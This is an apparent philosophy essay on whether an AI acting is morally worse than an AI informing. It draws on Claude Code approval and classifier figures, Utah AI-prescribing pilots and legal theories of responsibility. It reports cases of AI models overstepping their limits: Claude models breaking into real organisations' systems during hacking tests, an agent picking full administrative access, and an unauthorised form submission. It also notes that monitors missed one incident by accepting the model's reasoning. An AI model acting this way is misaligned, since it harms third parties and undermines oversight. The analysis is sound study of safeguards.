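An approval step is a safeguard only if people sometimes refuse approval. The best figures come from programmers working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a whole piece of work.

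Neither figure measures *k*. If 97% of the commands were safe and the users rejected exactly the others, a 97% approval rate would reflect perfect review. Users may also reject a plan because they want the program built differently, not because the plan is dangerous. Measuring *k* requires knowing which outputs are harmful before the reviewers see them.

Anthropic ran a trial with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

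If we replace the invented 0.7 with the measured 0.136, the risk of an approved action is 0.02 × 0.864, or about 0.017, compared with 0.02 for an unapproved one. At the 5% rate, which applies after a long session, the risk is 0.019. An approval step like this one therefore removes very little of the risk.

This number warrants caution. Anthropic ran the trial on its own product and published it to explain why it was asking users for fewer approvals. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a bad command than a programmer whose own files are at stake. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and people would presumably catch subtler ones less often.

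The trial also had no group that received the same commands as advice, so it can't show whether people check advice more carefully. They might, because following advice takes effort and each step gives them a chance to question it. But much advice about computers consists of a command to copy and run. Someone who pastes a command into a terminal has about the same chance to read it as someone who clicks "approve" on it, even though the AI has only informed the first person and has acted for the second.

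Users can also switch the check off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission requests, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. These users decided once, before they knew which commands the agent would choose. Their decision shows that they accept the general risk, but it gives them no chance to catch a particular mistake.

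People can instead save their attention for the cases where a mistake would hurt others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who lets the agent run without interruption on all his own programming. When it reviews other teams' code for him, he checks each item himself. His *q* is close to 0 for one kind of work and 1 for another, though the same agent acts in both.

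#### A check that isn't human

Anthropic's replacement for the permission requests is a classifier, a program that checks each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. It blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 commands given to the testers. With *k* at 0.89, the risk in the example falls to 0.0022.

According to the published counts, the testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. If the two had missed commands independently, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands that got past the classifier seem to have been harder for people to spot too, so a second check can add less than its own success rate suggests.

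Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Among those where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those where the classifier did the checking. This is weaker evidence than the trial because users chose their own mode, and those who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

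The classifier stops harms that come from excessive authority as well as from plain mistakes. An Anthropic employee once asked the agent to set up access for reading billing records, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier caught the mismatch without human help, doing the job of a manager who limits a junior employee's access.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah loosens the human check in stages while the AI's task stays the same. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state has allowed software from Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. Patients fill in a questionnaire and scan their face, and the software chooses a treatment. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* adds that the software can handle only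 treatments applied to the skin and must pass anything else to the company's clinicians.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians must independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the next stage, for up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the software has passed on.

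To see how much difference the check makes, suppose that the software makes a harmful mistake in 2% of prescriptions and that a physician who looks at a prescription with such a mistake catches it 70% of the time. These are the same invented values as in the bank transfer example, and the real rates could be far better.

| Stage | Harmful prescriptions that reach patients, per 10,000 | Mistakes that routine review catches later |
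|---|---|---|
| Two physicians approve first | 18 | – |
| One physician reviews all cases afterwards | 200 | 140 |
| One physician reviews a 10% sample afterwards | 200 | 14 |

The 18 comes from 200 × 0.3 × 0.3, which assumes that the two physicians don't tend to miss the same mistakes. In the later stages, all 200 mistakes reach patients. Review can still limit the damage, because a physician who spots an unsuitable cream a few days later can tell the patient to stop using it. Money sent in a mistaken transfer might be lost for good by then, so later review is a much better safeguard against mistakes with acne cream than against mistakes with savings.

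The patient also stands between the prescription and the harm at every stage, since nobody else applies the cream. But patients are poorly placed to judge whether a prescription is right, which is why they need a prescriber. They are more likely to notice a side effect, by which time some harm has already occurred. A person in the sequence can therefore catch a mistake only if they know something that would reveal it.

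The company can move to the next stage only with the state's written approval and after meeting safety targets, which include 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. These conditions are sensible, but they are weaker than they look as tests of how safe the software would be without physicians checking it. If no patient in the first stage is seriously harmed, that may be because two physicians stopped the bad prescriptions. The agreement rate is a better test of the software itself, but in the invented example the two physicians would object to 1.8% of prescriptions because of harmful mistakes, so the software could still meet the 95% target if they objected to few others.

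An earlier Utah pilot uses software from the company Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from its first five months, when physicians reviewed each case. They agreed with 91% of the software's recommendations to renew. For the rest, they asked for more information and a second physician looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

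So the first reviewer held up about 9 renewals in every 100, and a second reviewer would have allowed about 6 of those 9. The first reviewer may still have been right to ask, but checks have a downside, because stopping a good prescription leaves a patient waiting for medicine. The software made this kind of mistake too. It declined to recommend renewal in 28% of cases, and the physicians thought it overly cautious in 31% of those. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. Nobody had planted errors for them to find, so the results show how often they agreed with the software but not their *k*.

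In April, Utah's medical licensing board called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. According to News From The States, state officials declined because a physician still had to review each refill. They treated this human check as what made the system acceptable for now. That argument will weaken in the pilot's second phase, when the company will check only 10% of cases, according to Fierce Healthcare. The software may have proved reliable enough by then to need less review, but the state will need a different defence of the pilot.

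### Actions that nobody reviewed

The Utah pilots began with a human check that was meant to be temporary. In several incidents that Anthropic disclosed, no human decision came between the model's choice and its effect. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. The models had instructions to attack fictional targets in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them online.

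People had chosen the exercise, but the models then alternated between reasoning and action without any human turns, in runs that lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In one incident, a model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. If the model had been advising a human tester, the tester could have asked whether the company was the right one, though a tester who trusted the exercise as completely as the model did might still have gone ahead.

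The fourth incident dated from January, and Anthropic didn't identify it until August. A review months later can help a developer fix its models and warn the people affected, but it doesn't act as a filter for the original victim because the intrusion has already happened.

Anthropic also tested whether automatic checks would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its newer monitors, which can block an action while the model is working, caught such behaviour reliably. The classifier used in Claude Code would have blocked two of the three. But monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. A human reviewer who relied on the model's explanation could make the same error, and so could someone who received advice along with such an explanation. A bad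 recommendation is harder to catch when it comes with convincing reasons, so *k* depends on whether the reviewer has independent evidence.

A later disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes milder behaviour, including a case in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. The company says that the cases found so far had minimal effects in the real world. A person may have little time to check such a form. They can read and delete it until the model submits it, but afterwards the website's operator has it and they can only ask for it back.

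Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Lack of access often stops people who want to do something harmful, and this restriction places a similar limit on the models. Unlike an approval step, it works without anyone having to pay attention at the right moment.

### Where the check comes from

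Informing has a natural advantage over acting, because the person who receives the information can always choose not to act on it. When an AI acts, people can intervene only if someone has built in a way to do so. Across all of an AI's advice and actions, people would probably have more chances to prevent harm from the advice, and this may be part of why acting seems worse.

But the protection those chances provide depends on how people deploy and use the system. A programmer can remove the check on an agent's actions by changing a setting, and a state can restore the check on a prescription by requiring a physician's approval. Neither change turns information into action or action into information. A user who runs a chatbot's script without reading it has less protection than one who carefully reviews each step an agent proposes. On the reductive view, a mistake in the script is therefore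 a more serious risk than a mistake in the agent's proposed steps, all else being equal.

An AI that was always stricter about acting than informing would therefore misjudge many cases. It would treat a prescription that someone has approved as riskier than advice that no one has checked. It would do better to consider whether someone will review the output before it takes effect, whether that person could recognise a mistake, and whether they could still undo it afterwards.

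If the classifier catches 89% of dangerous commands and people catch 14%, an agent checked only by the classifier is safer than one checked only by people. Anyone who thinks human filtering explains the asymmetry, but values filtering purely as a safeguard, should therefore prefer the classifier. Some people will still think it matters that a human made the decision, even a tired one who approves nearly everything. They can't be valuing the human as a check on harm, because the classifier catches more of it.

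## The human decision as a transfer of responsibility

People who want a human to approve each action, even when a classifier would stop more harm, may be thinking about who is responsible for the outcome. If a user freely decides to rob somebody, the robbery seems to be the user's doing, and an AI that only explained the method seems less responsible. On this view, which we can call the transfer claim, a free choice moves responsibility from the contributor to the person who makes the choice, whether or not it makes the harm less likely.

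If the transfer claim is true, it is a problem for the reductive view. When a user is certain to go ahead, his choice prevents nothing, yet it would still take some responsibility off the AI that informed him. Calling this effect "human filtering" would only rename the difference that remains. A defender of the reductive view therefore has to show either that the transfer claim is false or that it applies to acting as much as to informing.

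### Free choices in the criminal law

The best-known version of the transfer claim comes from *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They held that a second person who does harm freely, deliberately and knowing what they are doing normally relieves the first actor of criminal responsibility. The second person must intend the harm or recklessly risk it, and must not be acting in concert with the first. Someone who acts on a lie or under a threat doesn't meet these conditions, so the person who lied or made the threat stays responsible.

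According to *Novus Actus and Beyond* (du Bois-Pedain, 2021), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, endorsed the principle in *Kennedy (No 2)*. A man had died after injecting himself with a drug the defendant had supplied. The judges reasoned that an informed adult of sound mind makes his own decisions, so the supplier hadn't caused the man to inject the drug.

The law of complicity can make people who help criminals guilty as accomplices. But Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, points out that an accomplice usually has to intend to help, whereas a person who causes a death directly can be guilty of manslaughter through recklessness. In one of his examples, a Californian case, a man had told two burglars about the contents and layout of his sister-in-law's home. The state's supreme court overturned his conviction because the trial judge had told the jury that it was enough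 if he knew what they were planning, when the prosecution had to prove that he meant to help them.

In an earlier article, Kadish had explained why the law needs separate rules for accomplices at all. Capps (2020), in *Accomplice Liability*, sets out the reasoning in steps:

1. The person who commits the crime is morally responsible for doing so.
2. People are morally responsible only for actions they freely chose.
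3. Earlier events do not determine a freely chosen action.
4. An action that earlier events do not determine has no cause.
5. So the accomplice did not cause the crime, and can be guilty of it only on some other ground.

Kadish offered this reasoning as the thinking behind the law and didn't say whether it was sound. Philosophers who believe that free will is compatible with determinism reject the third step. Capps isn't persuaded by the main argument for rejecting it, but he thinks the reasoning fails anyway, because it confuses a complete cause, which settles the outcome in advance, with a partial one. A free choice may have no complete cause and still have partial causes. An assistant's explanation doesn't settle that the user will steal, but it can be a partial cause of the theft.

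The courts do not apply Hart and Honoré's principle consistently either. If a gunman uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer shoots at him and kills the hostage, the gunman is still responsible for the death, even though the officer's choice is free and deliberate enough to support a civil claim for negligence. In *Wallace*, a woman threw acid over a former lover, and Belgian doctors later ended his life at his request. The Court of Appeal left it to the jury to decide whether his suicide had been reasonably foreseeable. The jury didn't convict her of murder, but the judges had not treated his considered decision as enough to rule out a conviction.

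Du Bois-Pedain concludes that judges weigh several factors, including how foreseeable the second person's conduct was. They also hold people responsible for intended results that came about in an unforeseeable way. Foreseeability is closely related to probability, so much of this fits the reductive view.

The rules on accomplices are also poor evidence for a moral claim because they serve practical purposes, such as letting people go about lawful business without constantly worrying about what somebody else might do with their help. An early draft of the Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal law, would have punished knowing help only if it "substantially facilitates" the crime. This limit took account of counterfactual impact, because the drafters thought that help a criminal could easily get elsewhere contributed too little to justify interfering with ordinary life.

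### The reckless son and the bald tyres

Kadish came to think such practical worries do not fully explain the law, because people feel it matters in itself whether a harm comes about through someone else's choice. He imagines a father who gives his car keys to his daredevil son, knowing the son hasn't learned to drive. The son drives recklessly and kills somebody. Most people would blame the father less than the son.

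One explanation is that the father's act was less likely to lead to a death, since the son still had to drive recklessly. To test this, Kadish describes a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter, skids and kills a hitchhiker. The accident happened only because it rained, the rain froze, and the hitchhiker was standing at the side of the road. The death was less likely when the driver set out because it depended on all three, but that doesn't make the driver seem less culpable. So an intervening choice seems to lower blame in a way that intervening weather does not.

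If that is right, the intuition behind the transfer claim doesn't depend on probability. But Kadish doesn't defend the intuition. He says he does not find it "convincing on a rational level" and calls its origin "a bit mysterious". He guesses that it is a product of evolution, like the urge for retribution.

Bazargan-Forward describes the idea as an intuition in search of a foundation. The phrase comes from a chapter title in Scheffler (1982), *The rejection of consequentialism*, where it refers to a different intuition. That intuition is that it is wrong to harm one innocent person even to stop five others from each doing the same harm to someone else. Both intuitions need a foundation. In the revised edition, Scheffler (1994) argues that the search for a rationale begins with finding that people share an intuition.

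Kadish's two cases are also badly matched. We compare the father with a son who behaved even worse, while the driver with bald tyres is the only person at fault. The father may therefore seem less to blame because his son is more to blame, even if he is no less to blame than he would be for a natural risk of the same size.

Bazargan-Forward has a better pair of cases for this purpose, although he uses it to make a different point. In one, an employee of a construction company carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when gales are expected, and the wind pushes the bulldozer backwards into property. If we add that each mistake had a 10% chance of leading to the same damage, the main difference is whether a person or the wind does the damage.

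It is hard to believe the transfer claim's implication that the employee is less to blame for leaving the keys than for forgetting the brake. The reason to remove the keys is to stop other people from misusing the bulldozer, so he can hardly excuse himself by saying that somebody misused it. He can say that the vandal is to blame too, which he can't say of the wind, but his own carelessness seems just as bad. Similarly, a developer trains a model to refuse requests from thieves because of what the thieves would choose to do.

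### A wrong to the person who helped

Bazargan-Forward doesn't try to show that the vandal's choice makes the employee's mistake less serious. He argues that the vandal acts worse because she wrongs the employee as well as the owner of the property. The argument has five steps:

1. Both of them make the damage more likely, he by leaving the keys and she by taking the bulldozer.
2. Only she can settle whether the other person contributes to the damage. He gives her an opportunity but can't make her take it, whereas by taking it she turns his mistake into a contribution.
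3. If she takes it, he becomes accountable. The owner of the damaged property may demand compensation from him, for instance if she escapes.
4. People have a claim against others not to use their acts for a wrongful end that they reject, when this would make them accountable for it.
5. So the vandal does two wrongs, one to the owner and one to the employee.

The employee is accountable whether the vandal or the wind makes him a contributor, but only the vandal can wrong him. The moral difference between the two cases therefore concerns only how badly the vandal behaves. Bazargan-Forward says that the employee's own conduct is no less bad because someone else made him a contributor against his will. He leaves open whether an intervening choice reduces a contributor's responsibility in some other way.

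The extra wrong can affect what we are justified in doing. Suppose we can prevent the damage only by breaking the vandal's wrist, and the damage isn't quite serious enough to justify this. Stopping her would also prevent the wrong to the employee, and preventing both might justify breaking her wrist.

The argument is harder to defend when nobody could collect anything from the contributor. If an assassin misses her target and kills a bystander who leaves no estate and no friends to compensate, the dealer who sold her the rifle will never have to compensate anyone for the death. Bazargan-Forward replies that the assassin has still wronged the dealer, because others would now be entitled to impose burdens on him if doing so would help. This is a real loss of status for the dealer, but it seems small compared with the killing.

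The argument gives another reason to think a burglar is worse than the teacher who taught him to pick locks, besides the greater risk that the person who does the harm usually imposes. But it doesn't explain the information–action asymmetry. If a user steals with an assistant's help, the user commits the second wrong by turning the assistant's contribution to an end it rejects. This makes the user worse but doesn't make the assistant better. And if an agent empties an account at a user's request, it doesn't commit the second wrong, because the user wanted the theft.

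An agent could commit the second wrong by acting without instructions. Suppose an honest user gives an agent access to his employer's accounts to prepare a report, and the agent uses that access to steal. It has used his trust for a purpose he rejects, and he may have to answer to his employer. This is a good reason to think an uninstructed theft is worse than an instructed one, and the difference resembles the one between Anthropic's two financial advisers. It doesn't show that an instructed theft is worse than explaining how to commit one.

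### When the contributor knows the plan

The employee doesn't know that a vandal is nearby, but an AI may know what a user intends. Bazargan-Forward thinks his argument can still hold when the contributor has such knowledge. He compares the contributor to a woman who goes out for ice cream in defiance of the gangs in her neighbourhood. She knows she will probably be mugged, but the muggers still wrong her. By the same reasoning, if a woman lends her car to a friend for an illegal race, the friend can wrong her by making her answerable for an injury, even if she foresaw that this would happen.

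The comparison makes the lender seem less blameworthy than she is, because going out for ice cream isn't wrong. Bazargan-Forward also requires that the contributor genuinely does not want the other person to go ahead. If the lender wants the race as much as the driver does, the driver isn't using her for an end she rejects, so there is no second wrong.

A contributor who neither wants the harm nor tries to avoid it falls somewhere in between. Bazargan-Forward describes a man who throws his gun collection out of his car window in a high-crime part of town. A criminal picks up one of the guns and commits a murder with it. Bazargan-Forward holds that the murderer has wronged this man, but that the man is in no position to complain because it would be hypocritical. A simpler explanation is that the man has no complaint because he didn't care enough about what would happen.

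Suppose a user tells an assistant that he is about to rob his aunt, and the assistant explains how to do it. The developer may publish a policy against helping thieves, but if its system helps everyone who announces a theft, the policy is weak evidence that the developer rejects the thefts. The developer's position is then close to that of the man with the guns. The argument therefore works best for a contributor who is careless about an unknown wrongdoer, and worst for one who knowingly helps.

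### Killing someone by telling the truth

Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, rejects the transfer claim using two nearly matched cases, one of informing and one of acting. Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that Omar believes the death was an accident. In the first case, Stringer tells Omar the truth, expecting him to take revenge, and Omar freely decides to shoot Mouzone. In the second, Stringer shoots Mouzone himself. In both cases, Stringer knows that what he does has a 0.8 probability of leading to Mouzone's death.

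Blomberg argues that Stringer is fully to blame for the killing in both cases. People directly control at most their decisions and bodily movements. When Stringer shoots, he controls his finger but not what happens to the bullet afterwards, just as he controls his lips and tongue when he talks to Omar but not what Omar then does. We blame the gunman for the death, and not just for bending a finger, because he acted freely, intended and foresaw the death, and brought it about in roughly the way he expected. All of this is also true of Stringer when he talks to Omar.

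Blomberg calls Stringer "fully" to blame, meaning that he has no excuse and that his blame is in proportion to the harm he intended and foresaw. Omar is fully to blame too. Stringer may have done a further wrong by making Omar a murderer. If so, informing is in one respect worse than shooting, because it also corrupts somebody.

One objection is that Omar is less reliable than a bullet because he can change his mind. He might, for example, spot a police car outside Mouzone's house and go home. Blomberg answers that responsibility depends on what a person can foresee, even when the chain of events is fragile. Someone who kills with an absurdly complicated contraption is still a murderer if he can predict that it will work. And since the probability of death is 0.8 in both cases, it already includes the chance that Omar changes his mind.

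Supporters of the transfer claim will say that a free choice stops responsibility from passing any further along the chain. Blomberg responds with a third case, in which Stringer uses fabricated evidence to convince Omar that Mouzone is a murderer. Many people would hold Stringer responsible for the killing, even though Omar still decides to kill. Stringer can predict the effect of the truth as well as the effect of the lie, so it would be odd if only the lie made him responsible.

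Hart and Honoré could reply that Omar's choice to kill is fully informed only when Stringer tells him the truth. But this doesn't explain why how well informed Omar is should affect how much *Stringer* is to blame. Knowing the truth plausibly makes Omar more responsible for what he does, but we can conclude that Stringer is less responsible only if we assume that any blame Omar takes on is subtracted from Stringer's.

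### Why blame need not be a fixed sum

Blomberg calls this assumption the pie model because it treats blame as a pie that the wrongdoers divide between them. Suppose a killing carries 100 units of blame. If Omar takes all 100 by choosing freely, none are left for Stringer. If they take 50 each, Stringer has halved his blame by getting someone else to pull the trigger. A murderer could reduce his share to one unit by recruiting 99 willing accomplices, even though his intention and the victim's death would be the same.

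It makes more sense to assess each person separately, by what they intended, what they foresaw and what they did. Stringer and Omar can then have 100 units each, and their blame can also differ. If Omar kills Mouzone with a brutality that Stringer had no reason to expect, the brutality adds to Omar's blame without transferring any from Stringer.

The pie model may seem natural because some consequences of wrongdoing, such as compensation, are fixed sums. If a thief steals £10,000 with an AI's help and pays it all back, the victim can't collect another £10,000 from the AI's developer. *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (Barry, 2019) holds that in a case like that of Robinson, who drowned because of other people's garden waste, each contributor has a strict duty to compensate for the harm. If one contributor pays the whole amount, the others owe less, but their moral responsibility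 for the harm isn't reduced.

Rejecting the pie model removes what may be the most tempting reason to think that another person's free choice lowers a contributor's blame, but it doesn't prove that such a choice never does. Another reason is what Kadish calls an ethic of individualism, the view that people's freedom to do lawful things should not depend on the wrongs that others might commit. This is a sensible reason to let a shop sell kitchen knives, and a chatbot explain how banks verify their customers, without investigating everybody who asks, but it is much less persuasive when the contributor has heard that the person plans to do harm.

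### Defending oneself against a contributor

A related debate in the ethics of self-defence asks whether a victim may harm someone who has only contributed to an attack. In a case usually called Gun, an attacker tells a friend that he means to kill someone but has lost his gun, and nags the friend until he lends him another. In Coercion, a Nazi orders a mayor to shoot a citizen and threatens to shoot a larger number if he refuses. Many philosophers think that the victim may kill the friend in Gun, or the Nazi in Coercion, if that is the only way to survive, even though someone else chooses whether to kill the victim in each case.

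One can accept this and still think that intervening choices matter by degrees. A single choice might reduce the friend's responsibility, but not enough to protect him, and the mayor's choice is hardly free. If there were more people in between, or if they chose more freely, the contributor might be safe from attack.

To test this idea, suppose ten people want to burn down a house with the owner trapped inside. If they stand in a circle around the fire, each throws logs onto it. If they stand in a line and pass the logs along, only the last person throws them on, and nine other people's choices come between the first person and the fire. If the owner can survive only by killing one of the ten, it would be strange if her right to kill a particular person depended on whether the group stood in a circle or a line.

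This counts against the idea that each intervening choice lowers responsibility, but the ten are acting together, and Hart and Honoré's principle doesn't cover people who act in concert. A better test is the man who tells the secret police where a family is hiding. He isn't part of the raid and doesn't control the police, and several officials have to make decisions before anyone dies. But it seems that the family may kill him before he talks if that is the only way they can survive, even though he would contribute only information.

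These judgments show that another person's later free choice doesn't remove most of the contributor's responsibility. They don't show that contributors are as bad as killers, because someone may lose the right not to be attacked without being the worst person involved.

Barry, replying to critics of the book he wrote with Øverland, says that a rich country also contributes to harm if it sells arms to a dictatorship that uses them to terrorise its own people. The sale enables the harm, and he regards knowingly giving others the means to do harm as a particularly troubling way of contributing to it. The regime's victims can tell the seller that they would have been fine if it had not been around, which they can't tell a country that merely failed to rescue them. Barry therefore groups enabling harm with doing harm and holds both to a stricter standard than failing to help, even though the dictator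 freely chooses to use the arms. This leaves room for doing harm to be somewhat worse than enabling it.

### A user who has already decided

Suppose a user tells an AI system that he is going to empty his aunt's savings account tonight. Nothing will change his mind, and he won't make any mistakes. In one version he asks for the method, and in the other he asks the system to make the transfer. His decision adds no uncertainty in either version, so it has no value as a filter. His choice is still free, since being sure what someone will do doesn't force him to do it. If informing him is less bad because the theft passes through his choice, then acting and informing differ in a way that uncertainty and filtering don't explain.

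Hart and Honoré's principle fits this case badly. It was meant for cases where a second person later exploits what the first has done. Here the user made his choice before he typed anything, so the AI joins a plan already under way and comes close to acting in concert with him. Bazargan-Forward's argument doesn't help either, because a system that knowingly serves the user's plan hardly rejects it. On Blomberg's account, the user's choice is just a predictable link in the causal chain.

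The transfer claim has a more general problem as a defence of the asymmetry. The user who asks the AI to move the money chooses the theft as freely as the user who asks for the method. If a free human choice takes responsibility off an AI, it should do so in both versions. Capps gives the example of a thief who programs a drone to take a woman's wallet. He has committed theft although he never touched the wallet. The same seems true of someone who directs an AI agent to empty an account, so in both versions a responsible human stands between the developer and the theft.

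The legal scholar Glanville Williams, in a passage that du Bois-Pedain quotes, placed responsibility on "the final wielder of human autonomy in the matter", which roughly means that the last free choice decides who is responsible. The user is the last human to choose in both versions. When the system explains the method, he chooses to use it, and when the system makes the transfer, no human makes a choice after his. Williams's principle therefore gives no reason to treat acting as worse, unless we extend it to AI systems and say that an agent can make a free choice of its own. If an agent is only a tool, like the drone, its part in the theft can't take any responsibility away from the user who directed it.

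## AI cases in which all three factors are equal

The case of the nephew who is certain to rob his aunt is almost a fair test of the reductive view. To make it fair, we also have to specify how likely the theft is to succeed, what happens if the AI system refuses, and what the user can still do once the system has helped.

Suppose the aunt has £10,000 in a savings account. The user has told the system that he intends to take the money, and he is as good with banking software as the system is. In the first version, Instructions, he asks how to empty the account, the system writes out the steps, and he follows them. In the second, Transfer, he asks the system to empty the account. The system prepares the payment and shows it to him, he confirms, and the system sends it.

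The theft has a 95% chance of success either way, because the bank's fraud department freezes 5% of such payments, whoever makes them. If the system refuses, the user will go to another assistant, which is certain to give him the same help with the same chance of success. In the earlier formulas, the share of askers who mean to steal (*m*) and the chance that the user goes ahead (*c* or *a*) are both 1. His chance of success (*e* or *s*) is 0.95, and so is the chance of a theft after a refusal (*r*):

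- added risk in Instructions: 1 × (1 × 0.95 − 0.95) = 0
- added risk in Transfer: 1 × (1 × 0.95 − 0.95) = 0

Without the other assistant, *r* would be 0 and the added risk would be 0.95 in both versions. Human filtering is also equal, since the user makes one decision after seeing the system's output and is certain to go ahead.

Verdicts on invented cases like these come from reasoning, not from experiments, and a careful reader may reach different ones.

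### What is still unequal

None of the three factors reflects who has the last chance to stop the theft. In Instructions, the user does, because they decide whether to steal after the system has made its contribution. In Transfer, the system does, because it sends the money after the user has decided.

The order of the steps can affect how much information the system has. In Transfer, the user has already confirmed when the system sends the money, whereas in Instructions the system can only predict what he will do. If he were only 60% likely to go ahead, the chance of a theft as of the system's last step would be 95% in Transfer and 57% in Instructions. If he is certain to go ahead, the prediction is as good as the confirmation, and only the difference in order remains.

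Helping seems wrong in both versions. The aunt loses her savings and nobody innocent gains. Someone else's readiness to help, in this case the other assistant's, is no better an excuse here than it was for the man who told the secret police where a family was hiding.

Blame seems equal as well. An AI system may not be able to deserve blame, but its developer can, and in both versions the developer has released a system that helps people who announce a theft. We might blame a developer more for giving a system access to payments at all, but the system has the same access in both versions.

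To ask how much good would justify helping, we have to remove the other assistant. If it would help the user steal anyway, the good he means to do with the money would happen whether or not the system helped. Suppose he needs the £10,000 for his sister's operation, and we vary how urgent it is. Hardly anyone would approve of the theft if she only wants the operation a month sooner, but many people would if she will die tonight without it and the aunt is rich. On the reductive view, explaining and transferring become acceptable at the same level of urgency. This is plausible, because in both versions the system must choose between the sister going without the operation and the aunt very probably losing her money. But someone who thinks that acting needs a stronger justification will expect transferring to require greater urgency than explaining, and may sincerely judge that it does.

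The two versions might also differ in what the developer owes the aunt as repair. The user owes the aunt her money back, but if he has spent it, she may turn to the developer. In both versions she can say that she would still have her savings if the system had refused. Many people would feel her claim is stronger if the developer's system moved the money. That may be partly because they assume the developer could reverse a payment its own agent made, so we should suppose that nobody can reverse it.

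### Moving the last step

We can change who takes the last step without changing the probabilities. In Final Button, the system fills in the payment form and the user presses "send". In Dictation, it tells him which keys to press and he types them without reading. In Trigger, it installs a program on Monday that will empty the account when he presses a key, and he presses it on Friday. A sixth case, Delay, is the same as Transfer except that the bank holds every payment for an hour, during which the user could cancel it with one click but is certain not to.

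| Case | What the system contributes | Informing or acting, as defined earlier | Who has the last chance to stop the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The steps | Informing | The user |
| Final Button | A completed form | Informing | The user |
| Dictation | Each keystroke | Informing | The user |
| Trigger | A program that the user starts | Informing | The user |
| Transfer | The payment | Acting | The system |
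| Delay | The payment | Acting | The user |

Final Button and Transfer could look identical on the screen. The user checks the aunt's account number and the amount, then clicks. In Final Button, his click goes to the bank, while in Transfer it goes to the agent, which then contacts the bank. It is hard to believe that this difference makes the system's conduct worse in Transfer, or that the aunt should receive more compensation. If an agent writes the payment order before asking for approval, and another program holds the order until the user clicks, the user still makes the last decision. A system that most people would describe as an agent acting with approval may therefore work like Final Button.

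Dictation also challenges the distinction between acting and informing, because it is a form of informing that closely resembles acting. The user types every keystroke the system dictates, but his judgment contributes nothing after he has chosen to steal. If a technician connected the system directly to the keyboard, it would produce the same keystrokes in the same order, but it would be acting instead of informing.

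An opponent of the reductive view could reply that the system in Dictation is really acting, using the user's hands. This is reasonable, since the man types without reading. But the reply distinguishes acting from informing by how much judgment the person exercises, and that judgment is most of what makes human filtering effective. The reply therefore makes the asymmetry look more like a difference in human filtering, which is part of the reductive view's explanation.

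Someone could accept all this and still think that Instructions and Transfer differ, just as day differs from night even though dusk is not clearly either. To decide whether they do, we need to explain what could make acting worse. Philosophers developed most of the theories that might explain this with human agents in mind, so applying them to an AI system involves some guesswork.

### The last chance to stop

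Whoever has the last chance to prevent a harm cannot leave its prevention to somebody else. That could explain why Transfer seems worse than Instructions. In Transfer, unlike in Instructions, the system takes the step after which only the bank can intervene.

Delay tests this explanation. The system makes the same payment as in Transfer, but the user then has an hour to cancel it, so the user has the last chance to stop it. If the system's conduct were worse in Transfer because the system had the last chance, its conduct in Delay should be about as bad as in Instructions. But when the user is certain not to cancel, the extra hour doesn't seem to improve the system's conduct at all. Someone who thinks it does must object to acting when nobody can intervene afterwards, not to acting as such. A developer could then meet that objection by adding a delay, even if the delay protected no one.

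It is also unclear why being last should matter. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses the work of the philosopher Ingmar Persson, who considers the idea that what a person does now matters more morally than what their past actions are about to cause. He calls this a "present-self-focus" and finds it mysterious. The last-chance explanation is puzzling in a similar way, because in Instructions the system could have protected the aunt just as effectively by refusing a few minutes earlier.

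Nathan Hanna's cases about past actions bear on Trigger. In one, a woman has put poison in a teapot, and a man will drink from it unless she warns him. Hanna thinks she must warn him even if she could save five other people from drowning instead. If she were not responsible for the poison, she should save the five. But she may not drive over an unconscious person on a mountain road to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea. So letting one's earlier act kill someone seems worse than merely letting someone die, but not as bad as killing them now.

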